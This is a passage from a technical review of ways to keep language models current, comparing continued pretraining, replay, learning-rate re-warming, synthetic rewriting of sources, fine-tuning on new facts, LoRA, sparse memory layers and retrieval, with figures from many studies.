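The paper's ranking of the methods is fairly consistent across model sizes and is probably right, but the size of the gains is doubtful. The text gives the baseline's average as 72.6%, which would put the updated model more than 4 points ahead, but the baseline's three scores in the results table average 76.0%, which makes the lead less than 1 point. The losses are also odd. With the strongest combination of methods, English loss falls from 2.50 for the 1-billion-weight model to 1.05 for the 6-billion-weight one. Ibrahim and colleagues saw loss on the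 Pile fall by only 0.45 when they used a model 24 times as large.

Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, the researchers added old text for replay without removing any new text, so 25% replay raised the compute per new token by a third and 50% replay doubled it. Using 25% replay was a better use of compute than training a larger model, but increasing replay from 25% to 50% was a worse one. When they extended the sequence to Arabic and Japanese with the 1-billion-weight model, forgetting grew with each added language without replay but stayed low with plenty of replay.

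*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Apple, went much further and updated a model 113 times. The team divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it on each later one in turn. The longer runs used 440 billion tokens in total, including the first 110 billion, which left about 2.9 billion for each update.

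The baseline was a series of seven models trained from scratch about two years apart, each on all the snapshots available at the time. Training them took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continually updated model required. At any given date, the newest of the seven represented the model a developer following this schedule would offer.

The best all-round method drew half of each update's data from the current month and half from all earlier months in equal parts, and lowered the peak learning rate with each update. Li and colleagues measured each model's loss relative to that of the last retrained model, which covered all 114 snapshots. On text from earlier months, the updated model and the retrained series were nearly equal, averaging 0.002 and 0.003 below that model. On text from the current month, the updated model averaged 0.016 above it and the retrained series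 0.037 above. The updated model had an advantage here because it was never more than a month old, while a retrained one could be two years old.

The 2.6-fold saving applies to a developer who would otherwise retrain seven times. With the same amount of training, updating gave a worse model. By the end, the updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens and the last retrained model on 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion as well, it fell behind the retrained series on both earlier months (0.025 above, against 0.003 below) and current ones (0.055 above, against 0.037). Updating did well in the longer runs because the developer could use the compute saved on retraining to train a single model on more tokens. Someone who needed one model in July 2024 and had nothing to start from would have been better off training from scratch.

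The right amount of replay varied with the subject. The table gives the gap in loss, on text from the same period as the latest training data, between each method and the last retrained model. Lower is better:

| Text | Updated, no replay | Updated, half replay | Updated, equal share from every month | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
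| PyTorch manuals | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| NumPy manuals | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| Wikipedia, facts that changed | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.035 |

The Python library PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying web pages from 2013 takes up training that could have gone to pages about it. NumPy, another Python library, dates back to 1995 and features most in the earlier snapshots. Models trained without replay got better at NumPy until 2016 and then got steadily worse. Mathematics changes slowly, so old pages are as useful as new ones, and the more replay the better.

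Replaying older data made surprisingly little difference to Wikipedia facts. Li and colleagues found that a model often scored highest on a given month of Wikipedia years after it had trained on that month's web snapshot. The web keeps repeating established facts, so a model that trains on new pages gets some replay without anyone adding it. This is encouraging for a developer who only wants to keep a general model current, but obscure facts that appear on a handful of old pages would not benefit in the same way.

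No method beat the retrained series on every test. On an average of 22 general benchmarks, the best updated model in the longer runs scored 50.1%, while the last retrained model scored 50.6% with half the training tokens. That gap is somewhat larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs of a single method, which was about 0.3 points. Li and colleagues suspect that the long first stage on May 2013 text left a lasting bias. Training that first-stage model on all the other months at once, instead of in sequence, gave 49.9%.

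### How far to raise the learning rate

These monthly updates worked best with a peak learning rate one-thirtieth of that used in the original pretraining, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the original peak. When Li and colleagues tried higher rates, the results got worse even on the newest text. An update of 3 billion tokens is too short for a model to recover from the large disturbance that a high learning rate causes.

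Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*. They took a model with 15 billion weights that had been trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on another 300 billion. They tried several ways of raising the learning rate again (re-warming), and all of them lowered the model's accuracy. The best schedule started from the low learning rate at which pretraining had finished and reduced it a further hundredfold.

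The length of the update can't be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues also used 300 billion tokens. Their update was as long as the original training, though, while NVIDIA's was less than 4% as long. NVIDIA also used nearly the same text as before, so it had less to gain from large changes to the weights. A yearly refresh of a frontier model, originally trained on tens of trillions of tokens, looks more like NVIDIA's case. A developer would probably want to re-warm such a model only slightly, or start from a copy saved before the final reduction in learning rate.

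The NVIDIA study's headline result is a 9% improvement of one method of continued pretraining over another. Before the extra training, the model averaged 48.9% on four benchmarks. Another 300 billion tokens of the original mix raised the average to 51.5%, and the researchers' own recipe raised it to 56.1%, which is 9% higher than 51.5%. Parmar and colleagues did not train a fresh model, so the result does not show an advantage over one.

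Most of their gain came from the choice of text. They gave more weight to high-quality sources and to subjects where the model was weak, and they added 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers once the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value. Adding question-and-answer text for the last 50 billion tokens, with everything else unchanged, accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points. Such text resembles what developers use in post-training, so some of this advantage might disappear after both models went through it.

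Returns also diminished quickly. The recipe scored 55.0% after 100 billion tokens, 56.1% after 300 billion and 56.8% after 1 trillion. Parmar and colleagues attribute this to the longer runs mostly repeating documents from the original training. A developer with a year of new text would have less of this problem.

### When old weights hold a model back

In some well-known cases outside language modeling, starting from old weights gave a clearly worse result. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a set of photographs until it stopped improving, then on the full set. They trained a second classifier on the full set from random weights. Both classified their training images equally well, but the first did worse on new images.

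On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, an 18-layer network scored 51.7% when it started from weights trained on half the images and 56.2% when it started from random weights. With Adam, a better training algorithm, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. On a harder set with 100 categories, they were 35.0% and 41.4%. The half set and the full set contained the same kinds of images, so a change in the kind of data can't explain the gap. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as more arrived.

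Higher learning rates and smaller batches could close the gap, but then the network took as long to train as one started from random weights, and its final weights bore little relation to the old ones. Multiplying all the old weights by a number such as 0.6 and adding a little random noise before each round let the network match a fresh one while still training much faster. Mallik and colleagues' method for growing language models uses a version of this technique, with a factor of 0.4.

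Gupta and colleagues describe their experiment as the language-model equivalent of the image-network experiment, but they got the opposite result. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a closer parallel, since their fresh model also trained on all the data, and they found that starting from the old weights did almost no harm. One likely reason for the difference is repetition. The image networks trained on the same half of the data up to 350 times before the rest was added, so they could easily memorize it. A language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, so it is much less likely to fit the quirks of particular examples. Re-warming may also help, since it moves the weights away from the solution they had settled on.

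A related problem, which researchers call loss of plasticity, takes longer to appear. It differs from forgetting in that the network gets worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a far simpler network.

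In another of their experiments, the network started with five categories of image and received five more at a time, up to 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points less accurate. This decline happened even though the network kept all the earlier images, so replaying old data alone is unlikely to prevent it. Dohare and colleagues had more success with a method that keeps resetting a small number of the network's least-used units to random values.

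It isn't clear whether large language models suffer from this loss of ability to learn. Gupta and colleagues looked for it by continuing to train earlier and later copies of the same model. The latest copy gave the best results, which they took as evidence that 300 billion tokens of pretraining had not damaged its ability to learn, but they tested only one update to one small model. The Apple experiment is a stronger test because it made 113 updates, and the model was still learning new text well at the end, but each update was tiny. None of these experiments put a large model through ten updates of a trillion tokens each.

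Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of trouble in language models after very long pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they took published copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, from many points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. Afterward, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance was level with that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

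These copies came from a single run in which the learning rate fell throughout, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

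A simplified mathematical model suggests why. In a two-layer linear network, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Suppose that someone adds noise of size γ to the weights of a network with d units per layer. Learning one more pattern of strength σ then changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

(2 × d × γ² − σ) × σ

While the patterns are strong, σ is larger than 2 × d × γ², and this lower bound is negative. Once training reaches patterns weak enough that σ falls below 2 × d × γ², the bound is positive, so each new pattern adds more fragility than knowledge. Making smaller changes to the weights, in practice by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, delays the turning point, but the model may then not learn the new task properly. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each new task, their small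 models with the most pretraining lost general ability on several tasks.

Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. Nobody has established that this ratio determines when the decline begins. If it does, the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier cost example would be safe, with 150 tokens per active weight. Small open-weight models would be closer to the limit. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

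The recipe for continued pretraining partly addresses this problem. It includes replay, which directly counters the loss of general ability and which Springer and colleagues did not use in their fine-tuning runs. But it also includes re-warming, which makes the problem worse because it changes fragile weights more. Springer and colleagues' results may partly explain why re-warming worked well for Ibrahim and colleagues' lightly trained models but harmed NVIDIA's, which had trained on 27 times as many tokens.

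OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, is an example of a successful restart. It learned the game, in which two teams of five compete, mainly by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training, during which OpenAI kept changing the network, the information it received and the version of the game. Each time, the developers carried over the old weights using a method they called surgery, which adapts the network so that it plays as well after the change as before. They did this more than twenty times.

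After OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, the team trained a new system from random weights, using the final design and settings throughout. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original's compute, and the new system won more than 98% of its games against the original.

The old weights were not the only cause of that. The second system also benefited from what OpenAI had learned in ten months of training the first, and it spent no time on settings that turned out to be poor. OpenAI could not have started with the cheaper second run, because it did not yet know the design. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major change would have stretched the project from ten months to forty.

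Most of a language model's training text stays useful, whereas a game-playing system like OpenAI Five learns largely from its own past games, including those it played badly. But language model developers, like OpenAI Five's, keep improving the design while a model is in use, and the recipe doesn't cover those changes. Every controlled comparison above between an updated language model and a fresh one used the same design for both, so the fresh model had none of the improvements that are normally a developer's main reason for starting again.

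## Experiments on teaching new facts by fine-tuning

A company that wants its model to know about a new product line may have only a few dozen documents, far less text than continued pretraining needs, and each fact may appear in them only once. Fine-tuning on such a small set is cheap, and the model soon learns to answer the questions it was trained on. But it may not be able to recall a fact when asked about it differently, or combine it with other knowledge. The training may also damage the model's existing knowledge.

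### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts a model already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been through post-training, and short factual questions from a dataset built on the public database Wikidata. They asked the model each question in ten prompts, each opening with four randomly chosen solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of the questions) and as highly known if the most likely answer was right in all ten prompts (24%).

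The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each copy on questions about other facts, so a lower score meant the model had become worse at using knowledge from pretraining.

Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had fallen along the way. A straight line describes the relationship well:

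Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The damage was worst when a model was trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that the training set didn't contain.

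Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues found three ways to reduce new hallucinations: stop training early, remove the unknown facts, or change the training answers for those facts to "I don't know". With the third method, 61.8% of the model's answers were still correct after 50 passes through the training data, but it answered only 56% of the questions. All three methods work by not teaching the model the new facts, so they help a developer who wants to teach a question-and-answer format but not one who wants to update a model.

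The experiment used one model and training sets of roughly 6,000 questions. Each new fact appeared as a single question and answer, repeated up to 50 times during training, and there is good evidence that repeating one wording is a poor way to teach a fact.

### Why one statement of a fact is not enough

Berglund, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities for *The Reversal Curse* (2023), then paired them at random. They fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when they gave a model the description and asked who it was, the right name was no more likely than a random word.

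This happens because next-token prediction on a sentence that puts the name first trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversed questions by training on every text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact. They also point out that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, since most facts are rare even on the whole internet and may never appear in both directions.

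Wording matters as well as direction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They wrote these details up as six-sentence biographies. Because the people were invented, the researchers could control exactly how often each fact appeared in the training text and how it was worded. They trained a model on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people and tested it on questions about the others.

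With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, it answered more than 96.6% correctly, according to a companion paper. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on only one version can predict the employer from the exact sentences before it, without having to connect the employer to the name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable clue to the employer.

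The model did much better with single biographies, scoring over 85%, when the researchers mixed questions and answers into the training from the start. They compare this to studying to pass the test.

These were small models trained on artificial text, but there is some reason to expect the result to carry over to larger models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, cites earlier work showing that small models like these store and use knowledge in much the same way as large ones. Anyone training a model on a small set of documents therefore has a problem that developers training on the web mostly avoid, because an internal manual usually describes a procedure only once, while the web describes well-known events in thousands of different ways.

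### Rewriting a small source many times

The main remedy is to have a language model write more varied text about the same material. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, first prompts GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and concepts in a text. It then gives GPT-4 Turbo the text again with two or three items from the list, and prompts it to describe how they relate in that text. Working through the pairs and triples produced 455 million tokens of new text.

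Yang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text for two passes, with some general text mixed in as replay. They then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the sources, without giving it access to them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4, from the model family that wrote the synthetic text, scored 51.3% under the same conditions. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens instead lowered accuracy. Plain paraphrases helped, but adding more of them raised accuracy much more slowly than adding more of the synthetic text did.

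It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a toy model in which a source is a network of links. One sentence may connect A to B and another B to C. A model trained on those sentences memorizes both links but not the one from A to C, which a rewritten text can state outright. Accuracy after t rewritten texts is then roughly

Accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ_k × (1 − a_k)^t)

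Here p is the share of all possible links that the source states directly, and C depends on how many more a reader could deduce by following chains of links. Rewritten texts state some kinds of link more often than others, so the sum runs over the kinds, where a_k is the chance that one more text states a link of kind k, and μ_k is the proportion of links of that kind. The common links appear early and the rest take longer, so progress slows. It stops at p + C because the remaining links don't follow from the source. In the experiment, each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points, with no plateau by 455 million tokens.

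Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, found that a simpler procedure works at least as well. They repeated seven fixed prompts until they had generated enough text. The prompts ask for a text's key concepts, a mind map of the text, the text's implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

| Source and method | Writer of the synthetic text | Synthetic tokens | Ratio to source | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
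|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 articles and books, EntiGraph | GPT-4 Turbo | 455 million | 350 | 39.5% | 56.2% |
| 265 articles and books, SPA | gpt-oss-120b | 27 million | 21 | 39.3% | 52.3% |
| 265 articles and books, SPA | gpt-oss-120b | 455 million | 350 | 39.3% | 57.0% |
| 200 Wikipedia passages, SPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 million | about 730 | 31.3% | 87.7% |
| 200 Wikipedia passages, SPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 120 million | 4,000 | 31.3% | 91.3% |

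In the Wikipedia experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the training text and was then trained on it, so no stronger model was needed. Its final score is almost the same as when it has the passages in the prompt. Simple paraphrasing also reached 86.9%, with the same 120 million tokens. Each answer in this experiment is a phrase in the passage, whereas the questions about books often draw on several parts of the text. This probably explains why paraphrasing did so much worse for Yang and colleagues.

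More text does not help if it is all alike. Tang and colleagues also tested SEAL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text. SEAL led with small amounts of text but plateaued at 74.2% because its outputs had become highly repetitive.

### What rewriting does to the cost

Training Llama 3 8B once on the original 1.3 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^16 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. At the earlier rate of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that costs 9 cents. Two passes over 455 million synthetic tokens cost about $60, which is 700 times as much but still trivial.

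Generating the text costs more than training on it. If a strong model costs $30 per million tokens of output, the 455 million tokens cost $13,650, not counting the source text included in every prompt. Tang and colleagues put the price of gpt-oss-120b at about a fiftieth of GPT-4 Turbo's, which would reduce the cost to around $270. A company could afford that for its manuals, and it could save more by generating less text. In the table, 27 million tokens produced 73% of the improvement that 455 million did.

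Rewriting a year of news and web pages would take far more training. The earlier cost example assumed 200 billion tokens of new text and an original pretraining run of 15 trillion. Expanding the new text by a factor of 350 gives 70 trillion tokens, nearly five times the original run. Training on them would cost about $58 million at the same rate, compared with $12.5 million for the original pretraining. Even at a ratio of 21, the update would need 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer who wants a cheap update therefore can't rewrite everything, and would have to limit rewriting to facts that matter and that the web doesn't already repeat.

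### Reasoning with new facts

Some of these experiments also test whether a model can use what it has learned. Tang and colleagues trained models on 609 news articles, expanded to 15 million tokens, and asked questions that need information from more than one article. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 60.9% to 86.6% and Llama 3 8B from 73.2% to 88.4%. But the scores before this training suggest that a model can answer many of the questions without the articles, so the test is weak.

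Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, designed a cleaner test. They took something the model had already learned, such as which continent each place belongs to, and assigned each continent an animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the claim that, in an invented novel, the emblem of Paris is the crab, without mentioning continents. Finally, they asked it about Munich, which wasn't in the training set. The model can answer correctly only if fine-tuning has linked the new fact about Paris to what the model had already learned about Europe.

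Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 kinds of fact in eleven open-weight models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights. Every model learned all of its training examples, but how well it extended them to new cases varied greatly from one kind of fact to another. Models tended to do better on new cases when, before fine-tuning, a simple linear formula could read the original answer from the model's internal numbers for the subject. This measure predicted success better than how well the model knew the original facts, which was not enough on its own. The correlation between the measure and success on new cases was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after they accounted for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and how many subjects and answers there were.

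So a small fine-tuning run can teach a model something it applies beyond the training examples, at least when the new facts follow a pattern that pretraining has already organized clearly. That is a reason to keep a good base model. It also means that two equally large sets of facts can give very different results, and a developer who checks only the training questions wouldn't notice.

### Why old answers go wrong

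Learning new facts could damage old ones in several ways. The model might run out of room. Fine-tuning might teach it a habit of answering whether or not it knows. Or the new facts might interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested these explanations against each other. (The lead author is Guy Kaplan of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.)

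They first repeated the 2024 experiment on open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not drop when they trained on known facts alone.

Next they taught the model the locations of invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The model learned both sets completely. With a million invented places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after learning the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points after learning the codes. If the model were running out of capacity, or just learning to guess, the codes should have done as much damage.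 With 10,000 places, names that combined realistic text with random code gave results in between, and the damage rose steadily as the model's internal representation of the invented names became more similar to that of real cities.

The researchers describe this with a formula much like the one for conflicting gradients. After a training step on a new fact, the model's score for answer y to an old question changes by about

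η × [u_y · (u_new − u_avg)] × (k_new · k_old)

η is the learning rate. The k's are the lists of numbers that represent the new and old subjects inside the model, and the u's do the same for answers, with u_avg being the average over the answers the model currently expects. The part in square brackets sets the size of the push towards the new answer. The last part, the overlap between the two subjects, determines which old facts receive it. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there, because Bergadena and Milan look alike to the model.

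Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. They froze one type and trained the other:

| Layers trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on old facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
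| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but with known facts only | none in the training set | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old knowledge because the model learns hardly any new facts, which suits a developer who is teaching a format. For an update, the second remedy, self-distillation, is more useful. The researchers train the model for one pass on known facts, save a frozen copy, and then add a loss term that grows as the model's predictions on the training examples drift from the copy's. With this term, the drop on old facts shrank from 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it (the gap was under 1.5 points). In a more realistic run on 15,000 general instructions, the drop shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7.

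Unlike replay, this method needs none of the old training data. Its main extra computation is passing each example through the frozen copy, which adds about 2 operations per weight to the usual 6, or a third more compute. The result is the most encouraging one here for updating models with little compute, but the score for new facts comes from the same questions the model trained on, so it doesn't show that the model can recall those facts when the questions are worded differently.

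Tests on long answers also support the idea that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 conversations and removed the claims that the base model could not reliably recall when asked in several ways. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, about a fifth of the factual claims failed that check. They fine-tuned the model on the edited conversations and had it write short biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that matched Wikipedia rose from 36% to 56%.

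Much of that improvement came from the model making fewer claims. It refused to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 before. The published shares imply that unsupported claims fell by nearly 80%, from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. In a separate comparison, training on half known and half unknown claims gave almost the same share of supported claims as training on unknown ones alone (39.5% and 39.1%), so a moderate amount of unfamiliar material may be enough to teach a model to make unsupported claims. The editing depends on which facts a particular base model has learned, so a developer who updates the base model would have to repeat the editing.

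### When a new fact contradicts an old one

An update often has to replace a fact, as when a company gets a new chief executive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied this with FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 Wikidata facts linking about 100,000 people, places and things. They taught models false replacements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. To teach each one, they used 150 questions about the new fact and, to limit side effects, 500 about other things. They then retested facts the models had previously answered correctly, one to five links from the replaced fact.

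The experiments used LoRA to update three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 2 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion. Across more than 130,000 tests, about 36% of the correct answers became wrong. Facts whose answer appears in many other facts were the most likely to go wrong, and changing one of them also tended to do more damage elsewhere. Larger models were no safer, and the smallest was the most resistant to errors in facts far from the one changed. This is a bad sign for frontier models, which are much larger than any of these four.

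To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a small set of popular facts. On the 9-billion-weight Qwen model, this reduced the share of broken answers from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting random facts instead reduced it only to 74.7%. The penalty is similar to Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, but it left far more damage.

Figures this high probably reflect a more general problem than errors spreading between related facts. In the 9-billion-weight model, 79.6% of answers broke at two links from the change and 74.6% at five, so distance made little difference. When the researchers taught the same model 100 changes at once on another benchmark, 89.9% of its correct answers about entirely different people and places became wrong. The training may have been too aggressive. The replacements were also false, so they contradicted everything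 else the model had learned about the subject, whereas a true update at least agrees with any recent text the model has already seen. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that changing one fact will leave unrelated ones unaffected.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and sparse memory layers

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, so one might expect it to do less damage to what the model can already do. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully trained model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best LoRA version, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. Full fine-tuning had almost reached LoRA's score after 4 billion tokens. But the LoRA model kept more of its earlier abilities, averaging 61.7% on three tests of common sense and basic science, compared with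 54.5% for the fully trained model.

On a much smaller set of programming instructions, about 73 million tokens, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's view that LoRA falls behind only when the data exceed what its added matrices can hold. For mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than in typical uses of LoRA, so the assumption that the necessary change is simple doesn't hold for this kind of training.

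LoRA's protection against forgetting isn't reliable either. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both learn the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial amount of old ability, and penalizing changes that mattered to old tasks recovered about 4 points.

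These comparisons are mostly about skills. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCo-ACE*, tested facts, in the form of news and newly notable people or things shown in images. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text:

| Method | New facts answered correctly | Average on six tests of existing abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 16.4% | 57.2% |
| LoRA | 18.6% | 45.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 20.1% | 31.8% |
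| Self-distillation | 20.9% | 55.1% |
| KORE | 25.2% | 47.0% |

Full fine-tuning raised the model's score on the new facts by less than 4 points and lowered its score on everything else by 25. Self-distillation did better on both. In the version tested, the model writes an answer, and a copy given the correct answer indicates how likely each word should have been. KORE adds varied versions of the new knowledge and restricts how the weights can change. Of the methods in the table, it taught the model the most, which fits the evidence on rewriting, but the model still got three quarters of the new facts wrong. Hong and colleagues' method builds on self-distillation and gives extra weight to the names, dates and other details that carry the new fact. It taught the model more than any of the other methods and kept existing abilities close to their original level.

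A more radical option is to change the model so that new facts have somewhere separate to go. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one of the 22 feed-forward layers in a model with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of them. When the model trains on a new fact, the method updates only the slots that this fact uses heavily and that ordinary text rarely uses. It ranks each slot i by

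score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] × ln[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

The first part is the share of all slot uses in the current batch that go to slot i. B is the number of batches of ordinary text that the researchers ran through the model beforehand, and b(i) is how many of those used slot i. With B = 1,000, a slot that all 1,000 batches used scores ln(1) = 0, however often the current batch uses it. A slot that only 9 of them used has its share multiplied by 4.6. The method trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

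The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory. It learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse memory as with the other two methods. It forgot much more when the researchers updated every slot that a fact used instead of only selected slots.

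This was a demanding test for the other two methods, because training on one fact at a time without replay gives them little chance to preserve what the model already knows. With both methods, the model learned much better from varied documents, but it still forgot more than it did with sparse memory. Lin and colleagues' model also had a memory table from the start of pretraining, which existing models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and again reports quick learning with little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the models learned little and became much worse at solving arithmetic problems. A developer making regular updates would need to add millions of facts over several years, and as more of them share the same memory slots, new facts could start to overwrite earlier ones in sparse memory too.

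## Fine-tuning compared with giving the model the text at run time

A developer can avoid all of these difficulties with retrieval, which doesn't change the weights and so doesn't overwrite anything the model has learned. Updating the weights is only worthwhile if it gives better answers than retrieval or costs less.

Usually, the developer splits the documents into passages of a few hundred tokens. A small embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts each question in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. More elaborate systems let the model run a search, read the results and search again.

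### Tests on recent events

A well-known early comparison is now three years old. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, used three models with 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 then wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each. The researchers trained the models on this text by next-token prediction, once on the original wording and once with ten paraphrases of each passage, and compared the results with retrieval:

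| Method (2023 models) | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Training on the original text | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

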